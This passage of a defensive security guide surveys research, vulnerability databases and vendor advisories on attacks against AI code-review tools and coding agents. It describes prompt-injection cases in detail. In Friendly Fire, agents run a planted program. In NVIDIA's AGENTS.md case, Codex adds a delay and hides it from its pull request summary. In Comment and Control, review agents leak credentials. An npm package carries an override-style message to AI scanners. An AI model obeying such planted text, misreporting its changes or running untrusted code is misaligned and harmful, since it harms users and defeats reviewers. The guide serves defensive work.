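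A team can use these differences to decide which study to rely on. If its tool lists vulnerabilities using a leading commercial model and keeps the results private, Thornton's reassuring result is the closest match. If its tool uses a cheap model to approve changes from strangers, SEVRA-BENCH is much closer, and the team should start by testing whether false claims of approval fool the tool.

### Questions to ask of a preprint

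1. **What did the researchers ask the model to do?** Finding flaws, labelling a function and approving a change are different tasks. The exact instructions are often in an appendix.
2. **What could the attacker see and change?** Look for access to the model's weights, its answers or its instructions. Someone who can only open a pull request has none of these at first, though public reviews reveal the answers.
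3. **What counts as one success?** It may be one attempt, the best of several or the last of many revisions. If the paper gives only the combined figure, the rate for a single attempt is lower.
4. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** GPT-4o lost 87% of the flaws it had detected, but it had detected only 46% of them. Its detection rate over the whole set fell by 40 points. In SEVRA-BENCH, the denominator is a set that the researchers had already filtered for difficulty.
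5. **How big an effect could the study have missed?** Find the number of results that changed in each direction and check whether the researchers repeated their runs. A null result from 30 samples says very little.
6. **How did the researchers decide that the model was right?** Keywords can reward repetition. Melo and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a rejection gave a security reason, with spot checks by hand. Sun and colleagues required a valid answer in a fixed format, which is stricter but further from a real review.
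7. **Which model, and which version of it?** "GPT" or "Claude" is not enough. The newest models in these studies date from around spring 2026, so a tool may already run on a successor.

A paper that does poorly on one of these questions can still be useful. For example, Thornton's scoring is crude, but the paper gives the counts of lost and gained detections, so anyone can redo the statistics in a few minutes.

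### How to follow arXiv without reading everything

arXiv sorts papers into categories and offers a feed of new ones for each. The most relevant are cs.CR, for security, and cs.SE, for software engineering. Reading either feed in full is a waste of time for a small team, because most of the papers have nothing to do with code-analysis tools.

A saved search of abstracts, sorted with the newest papers first, works better. A good first search combines "adversarial" with any of "vulnerability detection", "vulnerability detectors", "code review" or "code reviewer". Those words occur in the titles or abstracts of all five preprints discussed here, which come from separate groups using different methods. A second search should replace "adversarial" with "prompt injection", and a third should look for "malicious package" and "language model". If a search stops finding papers the team already knows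 about, its wording needs to change.

Once a week, someone can read the new titles and open the few abstracts that mention a tool like the team's. The abstract is usually enough to decide whether to file or discard the paper. When it isn't, the reader can usually answer most of the seven questions from the main results table and the limitations section. It's best to read both before the introduction, where authors make their broadest claims. Only a paper that describes a setup like the team's own is worth a full reading and perhaps a test.

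Google Scholar can send an alert when a new paper cites an older one, which catches papers that keyword searches miss. Alerts on two or three papers are enough. The related-work section of a recent preprint is also a quick way to find similar studies. Melo and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier work by Mitropoulos and others in which describing a change as safe made models less likely to detect a vulnerability.

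Authors can replace a preprint at any time, and arXiv keeps the earlier versions. The study by Sun and colleagues was first known for "semantics-preserving" evasion, meaning that the edited program behaves exactly as before. The later title claims only that the code still parses and compiles, and Sun and colleagues say they don't claim identical behaviour when it runs. Even in their compiler test, 9.1% of the renamed functions failed. A team should record the version number with any figure it copies, and check the latest version before acting on the figure.

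## Vulnerability databases: from a 2019 antivirus bypass to today's records

Preprints mostly describe weaknesses in models, so security teams usually use vulnerability databases to learn about flaws in particular products. Most of these databases build on the CVE Program, which gives flaws standard numbers so that vendors, scanners and customers can identify the same flaw in the same way. MITRE runs the programme with funding from CISA. Approved organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products.

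This works well for a bug that exists in one version and is gone in the next. Attacks on learned models are harder to record, as two early cases show.

### Cylance: a working bypass without a CVE number

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it. SecurityWeek reported that Skylight's researchers had noticed that the product seemed to give special treatment to files from a certain video game. When they appended strings from the game to malicious files, the model classified most of those files as harmless.

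The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, described the problem two weeks later in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests gave 50%. The files included well-known malware such as Zeus and Dridex, but the researchers had altered them, so this counts as a proof of concept by the grades used here, not a real attack.

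Cylance sent customers an automatic update three days after the publication and called the flaw "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the update to stop the published strings, but thought that the model's remaining features would almost certainly allow similar tricks. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

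All of this is in the note's free text. The structured fields contain very little. The CVE field is "None", and the severity field has a blank vector and a base score of 0, so sorting the notes by severity would put this one at the bottom.

CERT/CC gave no reason for the missing CVE number. Numbering authorities had accepted antivirus bypasses before. Vulners' *CVE-2018-12238* reproduces a record for a bypass of a signature-based engine in Norton and Symantec products and lists the versions that fixed it. GCVE's *CVE-2012-1425* describes antivirus evasion through flaws in products' file parsing.

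The alerts about the note were not reliable either. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) warned in its original email to subscribers that an attacker could "take control of an affected system". The version now on CISA's website correctly warns of a bypass of antivirus detection, so a team that read only the email would have prepared for the wrong problem.

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a broader note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Under its formal definition, an attacker can take an input x and find another, x′, that differs from x by less than a chosen amount ε but gets a different label. CERT/CC named no vendor and offered no specific fix. It recommended training models on examples of attacks and placing other defences around them. The advice is sensible, but the note doesn't help a team decide which product to deal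 with first, because the vulnerability affects practically every neural network.

Specialised databases can describe such attacks better. Unlike CVE records, the AI Vulnerability Database's entry for Cylance, AVID (2023), has fields for the type of attack ("Adversarial Example") and the stage at which it occurs (deployment).

### Proofpoint: a CVE number with little behind it

Proofpoint Email Protection put spam scores in email headers. Researchers showed that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them and study the copy to learn what kind of email gets a good score. This attack did receive a CVE number. The table compares its record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, with a more recent one for GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio. There, Copilot is a coding assistant rather than a dedicated reviewer, but it also reads code that an attacker may have written.

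| Field | Proofpoint, CVE-2019-20634 | Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and date | MITRE, March 2020 | Microsoft, August 2025 |
| Vendor and product | "n/a" | Microsoft Visual Studio 2022 |
| Affected versions | "n/a" | Version 17.14, up to the fixed release |
| Description | An attacker can copy the model and craft emails that get better scores | Command injection lets an attacker run code locally |
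| Weakness type | "n/a" | CWE-77, command injection |
| Severity | 3.7 (low) | 7.8 (high) |
| References | Researchers' slides and code, Proofpoint's replies | Microsoft's advisory |

The Proofpoint record identifies the product only in its description, so a program that compares a company's software inventory with the vendor, product and version fields would find no match.

The severity score is also misleading. It reflects a small loss of confidentiality, from what leaks out about the model, and no effect on integrity or availability. A malicious email that gets through adds nothing to the score, because the scoring system, CVSS, has no measure for a detector that gives the wrong answer. A trick that makes a code scanner miss a serious flaw could score similarly low, even if the flaw later lets an attacker into the company's systems.

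The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies CVE records and adds detail to some of them. In NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), NIST gives the weakness type as CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. It already had a closer match, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. NVD analysts normally choose from a shortened list, which may explain the choice.

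Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack matters. According to Proofpoint, the researchers copied an intermediate score used for spam, not malware, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. It also said most customers used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but it still listed every version as affected and explained how to keep the scores from leaking. The CVE record includes none of this and only links to the response. The response's page title swaps two digits of the CVE number, so it's worth searching by product name as well.

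### What the newer record leaves out

The Copilot record is much more useful because it lists a product and a range of versions, so a team can check whether it is affected and install the fix. It also comes from the vendor, which is best placed to know what it changed.

However, the description doesn't mention prompt injection. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported the flaw, explained that text in a project could make Copilot change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking the user. Anyone searching CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss this record.

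The severity details can also mislead. They class the attack as local and requiring user action, but "local" refers to how the vulnerable program receives the harmful input. A remote attacker can still write the text. A team should read the researcher's account before deciding that a local flaw can wait.

### Which attacks get a CVE number?

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally apply to applications and frameworks, not models. It puts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups: flaws in the software around the model, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour, including susceptibility to adversarial input. It thinks only the first group belongs in the CVE system. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it would benefit from this rule. But an AI working group also emphasised that most problems arise in applications, according to minutes of the CVE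 Board, which oversees the programme. The group's draft guidance covers prompt injection, so a flaw isn't excluded merely because the attack passes through a model.

The assignment rules also favour flaws that a vendor can fix. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* explains that a numbering authority should issue a CVE number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will be public, and the product falls within its scope. The rules for flaws that affect several products depend on whether each flaw is "independently fixable". Microsoft could stop Copilot from changing a sensitive setting without permission, but no comparable change stops a language model from ever trusting a misleading function name.

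This also explains the Proofpoint record. Proofpoint could not make its classifier impossible to fool, but customers could remove the scores from their email headers. The Cylance case is less clear because the company's update fixed the published attack but probably not the underlying weakness. People could reasonably disagree about whether that deserved a number.

Whether a flaw in an AI code-analysis tool gets a CVE number depends largely on what the attack makes the tool do. If a comment in a pull request gets an AI reviewer to publish a password, the flaw could well get a CVE number, because the vendor can restrict access to passwords. If a similar comment makes the reviewer report no problems, the flaw probably won't get one, although the attack could do just as much damage if it lets a backdoor into the product.

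CWE now has a type, CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts from outside input without handling that input safely. But according to the mapping guidance reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, an indirect prompt injection or a jailbreak may have a different root cause. The same technique can therefore appear under CWE-1427, command injection or a failure of access control, so searching for CWE-1427 alone can miss relevant records.

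### Promptfoo's entry: a lab result in the form of a vulnerability

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, has a database of language-model vulnerabilities. One entry, *Semantics-Preserving Detector Evasion*, looks a lot like a vulnerability record, with an identifier, a description, a list of affected systems and advice on mitigation. Its impact section describes malicious code passing automated security checks.

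The entry rests entirely on the preprint by Sun and colleagues, who used optimised strings to hide vulnerabilities from language models. Promptfoo acknowledges that its identifier is internal and "not an official CVE identifier", gives no severity rating and notes that no independent reproduction has been documented. But these details come at the end, after the alarming parts. The entry also repeats the claim that the edits don't change how the program runs, which Sun and colleagues have since dropped.

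The entry would be a poor candidate for a CVE number. It lists automated code review tools as a class, along with several models, as the affected systems. Sun and colleagues tested models with their own instructions and did not attack a commercial reviewer. No single fix covers all five of their edits. The finding is still a lab result, even though it has a database entry.

A version of this attack would qualify if a vendor promised that its reviewer removed all comments before analysis and someone showed that some still reached the model. That would be a flaw in a named product with an obvious fix. The model's susceptibility to the strings would still not get its own number.

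Promptfoo's database is a useful index of research, but a team should file the paper that an entry cites as its evidence, rather than the entry itself. Otherwise the team may count the same experiment twice.

### The databases in late 2026

The yearly number of CVE records has more than doubled since 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts had already passed the year-end forecast of 96,000 that O'Flaherty (2026) cites in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

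Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock, a vulnerability statistics site, adds that more organisations can now issue numbers. Neither explanation implies that attacks on AI code-analysis tools have doubled.

A search for "Anthropic" will mix flaws in its products with flaws that its models found in other software, so the exact name of the tool is a better search term. The CVE Program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of this year's CVEs up to 9 November.

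The NVD can no longer add detail to every record. A US inspector general found that the backlog had grown to more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical.

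All other records still appear, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate work. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one. These changes may make little difference for a widely used product such as Copilot. They are more likely to affect a small vendor's code reviewer, and a record as bare as Proofpoint's could stay that way. The label reflects NIST's estimate of risk across the country, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a team that depends on the tool. Anyone can email the NVD to request more attention for a particular record (NIST, 2026).

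Two other databases can fill some of the gaps. The GitHub Advisory Database covers flaws in open-source packages, including some without CVE numbers. It also has separate entries for malicious packages, which the CVE rules mostly exclude. The EU Vulnerability Database, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA opened in 2025, combines CVE records with information from European response teams and other sources.

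| Source | What it accepts | Use for an AI code-analysis tool |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Flaws that a numbering authority recognises | Search for the tool and its main components by name |
| NVD | All CVE records, with extra detail for some | Check versions and severity, but don't read much into empty fields |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Flaws in open-source packages, and malware | Best for tools installed from npm or PyPI |
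| EU Vulnerability Database | CVE records and European notices | A second source, especially on exploitation |
| CWE | Types of weakness, not individual flaws | Understand or compare records |

None of the four databases of individual flaws is built to collect ordinary evasion results. They may also miss flaws in hosted tools. The CVE Program accepts flaws in services that run only on a vendor's servers, but the vendor may fix one without publishing anything. Finding no entries for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

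### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is much shorter because it lists only flaws that have a CVE number, a clear remedy and evidence of real attacks. US federal civilian agencies must deal with each one by a deadline, and many companies use the list to decide what to patch first.

CISA abandoned fixed deadlines in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Deadlines can now differ widely between flaws. *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026) describes two flaws in a remote-access product that CISA added on the same Friday. Agencies had three days to deal with one and two weeks for the other.

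CISA's KEV catalogue grew by 324 entries between 1 January and 27 November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Earlier in November, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) put the figure at around 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned this year, probably because it left out older flaws that CISA added in 2026. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its broader list of exploited vulnerabilities this year, according to Clubic, which is a good reason not to treat CISA's catalogue as complete.

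If a flaw like the one in Copilot were listed in CISA's catalogue, that would be a reason to update immediately. Under the grades used here, the listing would count as at least a sighting, but not necessarily as a confirmed effect, because CISA also counts failed attempts. If the flaw is not listed, the team knows only that CISA has not confirmed any exploitation or has not yet added the flaw.

Most evasion techniques have no CVE number, so their absence from the catalogue doesn't show whether attackers are using them. To find that out, a team has to look at reports on malicious code and real attacks.

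## Vendor advisories: two exploits against Claude Code and Codex

A vendor advisory is usually the most reliable source for which versions of a product have a flaw and which version fixes it. But vendors publish advisories only for flaws they acknowledge. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that led to no known advisory, CVE record or announced fix. Coding agents can run commands and edit files, so a successful attack can do more than distort a code review.

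### Friendly Fire: a security review that runs the attacker's program

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the effects of AI, published an attack called Friendly Fire. The primary report is the institute's *Exploit Brief*. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, added a few files and asked each agent to test its security.

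The added documentation recommended a script as a routine security check. The script launched a hidden program, and a harmless source file next to it made the program look legitimate. The agents inspected these files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
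| Required mode | Auto-mode | Auto-review |
| Extra plugins or settings files | None | None |
| Outcome | Ran the hidden program | Ran the hidden program |

In both modes, an AI classifier approves commands that it rates as safe, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The AI Now Institute calls this an "out-of-the-box" configuration, but The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that users have to switch these modes on. Daniel Vaughan's commentary *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026) argues that Codex's default settings block the attack. A team should therefore check which mode its agent runs in before it checks the version number. The table lists only the versions that the researchers tried.

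Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both models still ran the program. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't say how many times they tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

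The demonstration stopped once the program had run, and The Hacker News knew of no use by real attackers, so this is a proof of concept. A cruder attempt did appear in real software when the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't.

The AI Now Institute recommends keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems, or whose output informs security decisions. That last condition would rule out most AI scanning of third-party code. The experiment doesn't support it, because a scanner that can't run commands could not have launched the program. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI makes a similar objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees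 that a model update won't solve the problem, but blames setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process. Microsoft's rule about AI workflows is based on much the same idea.

### No known reply and nothing to install

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack and offered to help reproduce it, although it fell outside the scope of the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company is known to have replied publicly.

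An unannounced fix by a vendor remains possible, and the researchers warn that changes on the vendors' side could alter the results. A team can check its own setup with the public copy of the exploit, which contains a harmless program in place of the malicious one. It should run the test on a disposable machine with no passwords or access keys and watch whether the agent starts the program.

Anthropic has patched other attacks on Claude Code. The AI Now Institute counts three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, and cites two CVE records for flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain the commands it runs. In those cases, the software failed to enforce a limit, which a programmer could fix. In Friendly Fire, the model misjudged a file it was allowed to read. That is probably why the attack fell outside the disclosure policies, even though it can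 still infect a user's machine.

### NVIDIA's finding: a dependency that gives Codex orders

OpenAI did explain its reasoning in an earlier case. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file with standing instructions for coding agents, and Codex treats the file as trusted. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested what would happen if a malicious library wrote that file.

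The team built a small program that depended on such a library, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and created an instruction file. Codex followed the instructions, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its pull request summary. It also inserted a comment to stop AI summarisers from mentioning the change.

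NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what the attack made possible beyond what an ordinary compromised dependency already allows, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the diff (the list of changed lines). NVIDIA answered that manual review of diffs has limits and that attackers could use AI to adapt their methods. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and planned no changes.

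OpenAI's argument is strong, particularly for this example, because the attacker's library could already run code during the build. The finished program also called the library, so the library could have delayed the program without help from Codex. NVIDIA itself calls OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment".

NVIDIA published anyway because the agent gives a compromised dependency a new way to cause harm. The library can get the agent to change the project's own code and describe the change misleadingly, and the delay would remain after someone removed the library. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not treating this as a flaw in Codex, but a team whose reviewers rely on AI summaries still needs to know about it.

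NVIDIA credits the comment with keeping the delay out of the summary, but the instruction file also contained a command for Codex to hide the delay. The post describes no test with the comment alone, so it doesn't show whether the comment would fool a separate AI reviewer. NVIDIA recommends using other agents to audit AI-written pull requests. Those agents would read the same comment, so a team should test them with a harmless version of it before relying on them.

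The case has no known advisory or CVE record. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page dates the post to 20 April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's decision. Someone who followed only OpenAI's notices would probably have missed the attack.

TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* describes CVE-2025-61260, a flaw that let an attacker use a project's settings to run commands on a developer's machine. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0. OpenAI has also fixed a command injection flaw in Codex that could expose GitHub access tokens, according to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*.

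### Review agents inside GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start an agent whenever someone opens a pull request or an issue. The agent then runs on a machine that may hold access keys and reads text that a stranger may have written. Microsoft found an attack on Claude Code GitHub Action, one of several such findings this year, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in May 2026.

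In April, Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Instructions in pull request titles, issues or comments made three agents reveal credentials through GitHub itself. The most relevant target was Claude Code Security Review, which looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported that it posted its own access keys as findings.

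OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests from forks by default. Not every stranger could therefore have done this. However, a project can choose a workflow trigger that removes this protection, and the protection doesn't cover instructions in issues. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent also needed someone to assign the malicious issue to Copilot.

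Anthropic had given some warning. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a VentureBeat article reposted by diyhaven858, quotes an Anthropic system card (a published document about a model's tests and risks) that describes Claude Code Security Review as "not hardened against prompt injection". A team choosing a code-review tool should look for such warnings in system cards, because no advisory feed would include them.

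Elad Meged of Novee Security, which uses AI agents for penetration testing, attacked workflows in the vendors' own repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that each time he reported a flaw in Claude Code Action, Anthropic patched it and paid him, and he learned from the patch where to look next. By the last round, he could extract secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving anything in the logs.

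Meged says that Anthropic's fixes weren't careless, but that paying for each bypass separately makes the problem look solved when the same weakness keeps returning. A harness, the software around the model, may approve a command because the command only reads data, and a later step may then publish the output, even though each step looks safe by itself. His company would benefit from more demand for testing for such weaknesses, but the repeated successful attacks support his point.

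Both researchers' findings are proofs of concept. The table shows what a customer could have found in official records.

| Finding and tool | Vendor's response | Advisory or CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control: Claude Code Security Review | Rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid a bounty | None when the finding became public |
| Comment and Control: Gemini CLI Action | Paid $1,337 | None when the finding became public |
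| Comment and Control: GitHub Copilot Agent | Called it a known limitation, later paid $500 | None when the finding became public |
| Novee: Claude Code Action | Several patches and bounties | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | Changed which projects it trusts when no person is present | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, rated 10.0 |
| Novee: Codex | Released mitigations | None known |

The claim that Comment and Control has no records comes from *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, an article on the minor site VibecodedThis, so a team should check for later entries. Still, it is striking that Anthropic rated the flaw as critical without publishing an advisory at the time.

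eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* is the main source for the vendors' responses to Novee. Anthropic released several patches before the CVE record appeared, so anyone who waited for the record missed the earlier fixes. 송 (2026) gives a different impression of Anthropic's reply in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, on the Korean news site Wikitree, reporting that Anthropic described the behaviour as working "as designed". Novee presented more than one finding, so Anthropic may have fixed some and defended others.

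Updating the agent may also not be enough, so each project's owners have to check what their own workflow allows. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That figure measures possible exposure, not the number of victims.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack on a bot that labels issues for the Codex project. The attack started with a prompt injection and chained further steps towards the package developers use to install Codex. There is no known case of a tampered release. The bot doesn't review code, but the finding shows why a team should include such bots when it lists its agents.

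### Disagreements about what counts as a vulnerability

Vendors can respond differently to the same flaw. Users can pin a plugin to a reviewed version so its author can't change it unnoticed, but the security company AIR found that four coding agents didn't check that they had received the pinned version. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot by 18 September, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

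AIR had working exploits for all four agents, so the differences don't reflect doubts about whether the attack worked. They do make the existence of a patch a poor test of whether a flaw is real. A patch for one attack is also little evidence of protection against another. Three of the Claude Code versions that ran the Friendly Fire program, for example, were newer than the version that fixed the plugin flaw.

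User consent is another source of disagreement. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, discusses a flaw in which an agent asked permission to change one file but would have changed a more sensitive one. A vendor can argue that the user approved the change, but Hyrax argues that consent requires accurate information. This is convincing here because even a careful user would have approved the wrong change. Anthropic later said that Claude Code had warned about such redirected files since version 2.1.32, which was released before the security company Wiz reported the problem.

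Hyrax also compares vendors' replies to reports that an agent could run a program planted by an attacker. OpenAI closed the Codex report as "Not Applicable". GitHub assigned a CVE number for Copilot CLI and paid a bounty, then lowered the severity. Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigned a CVE number with a severity of 8.8 for its coding tool Kiro and fixed the flaw. The products may differ in ways that justify some of the differences in response, so a team should compare the conditions of each attack before deciding that one vendor is more careless than another.

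### Where vendors announce flaws

No single feed covers all these products, so the table lists the main places to look. The Security tab is the section of a GitHub repository where its owners publish advisories.

| Maker and tools | Advisories | Release notes | Rules for reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code, Claude Code Action, Claude Code Security Review | Security tab of each tool's repository | Claude Code changelog, releases in each repository | Vulnerability disclosure policy and bug bounty |
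| OpenAI: Codex | Security tab of the Codex repository | Codex changelog and repository releases | Coordinated disclosure policy and bug bounty |
| GitHub and Microsoft: Copilot, AI Scan | Microsoft's Security Update Guide, Security tab of the Copilot CLI repository | GitHub Changelog, Visual Studio release notes | GitHub's bug bounty, Microsoft Security Response Center |
| Google: Gemini CLI | Security tab of the Gemini CLI repository | Repository releases | Google's Vulnerability Reward Program |
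| AWS: Kiro | AWS Security Bulletins | Kiro changelog | AWS vulnerability reporting page |

A team needs to follow only the tools it uses, including their separate components. For example, Claude Code Action has its own repository, so its notices may not appear with those for Claude Code.

Release notes are worth monitoring because fixes often arrive before CVE records. Intelligibberish's *Clone a Repo, Lose Your API Keys* (2026) repeats a timeline from the security company Check Point for a group of flaws in Claude Code. Anthropic released the first patch on 26 August 2025, 38 days before the first CVE record, and the final patch on 28 December, 24 days before the second. Check Point published its findings on 25 February 2026, six months after the first patch.

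Anyone who installed updates promptly would have been protected well before the public explanation. But release notes can be brief, and a line about stricter permissions may not reveal that an attacker could steal a key. The finder's report normally explains the conditions for the attack, so a team can check whether it was exposed before it updated.

Reports from the people who find flaws are even more important when there is no fix to announce. In September 2026, researchers disclosed eight flaws that let settings in a project received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four remained unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). A team could still respond by keeping those agents away from untrusted projects.

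Disclosure can also take time after a researcher contacts the vendor. PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* (2026) gives the disclosure timeline for a flaw OpenAI has since fixed. PromptArmor reported it on 21 April through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports. HackerOne asked for more details on 6 May and validated the report on 14 May. PromptArmor published its findings a week later.

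Bug-bounty rules list attacks that a vendor doesn't intend to treat as security flaws. The rules seldom contain news, so a team should read its vendor's exclusions once and check them again when the rules change. If the exclusions cover attacks that mislead a model through ordinary project files, the team will have to look for those attacks in researchers' reports and test for them itself.

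## Malicious packages: the npm plugin that addressed its scanner

Vendor advisories rarely show whether a real attacker has used a technique. Malicious packages are better evidence because researchers can read the files the attacker published. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a password-stealing package on npm also contained a message to AI scanners. A public database had listed one version of the package as malicious 21 months earlier, but developers could still download it.

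### What the package did

The package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitated the name of eslint-plugin-unicorn, a popular add-on for a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. Security researchers call this typosquatting. The publisher, an account named "hamburgerisland", copied the real add-on's README, but the package contained no checking rules.

npm lets a package run a script as soon as someone installs it. This package's script collected the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read and which often include passwords and access keys. It then sent them to an address at Pipedream, a legitimate automation service, so the traffic looked ordinary.

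Koi's scanner also found a sentence in version 1.2.1 of the package, stored in a variable called "prompt". It contained a request to forget everything and a claim that the code was legitimate and internally tested. The program never used the variable, so the sentence was probably there for a language model reading the source code. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 package, versions* (2025) describes it slightly more cautiously, as text that "can be interpreted as" an attempt to affect AI scanners.

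### Who knew what, and when

OSV, an open database of flaws and malicious code in open-source packages, holds the package's public record, *MAL-2024-1019* (2024). The first entry in the record came from Package Analysis, an automated scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

| Date | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | OpenSSF Package Analysis | Listed version 1.1.6 as malicious because it contacted a suspicious domain |
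| After that detection | hamburgerisland | Released more versions, up to 1.2.1 |
| December 2025 | Koi Security | Reported the sentence in 1.2.1 and traced the malicious code back to 1.1.3 |
| 2 December 2025 | GitHub, which owns npm | Extended the OSV record to all versions, without mentioning the sentence |
| 2 December 2025 | Snyk | Published its own record for all versions, which mentions the sentence |
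| Later, date unknown | npm | Replaced the package with a placeholder |

Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* lists the placeholder as a "security holding package". According to Koi, npm had taken no action before the report. Koi gives no release date for version 1.2.1, so the sentence addressed to the scanner could date from early 2024 or much later.

OpenSSF's entry listed only version 1.1.6 as malicious, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports that OpenSSF had already labelled the versions back to 1.1.3 in February 2024. A tool that checked the entry for exact versions would not have flagged 1.1.3 or 1.2.1.

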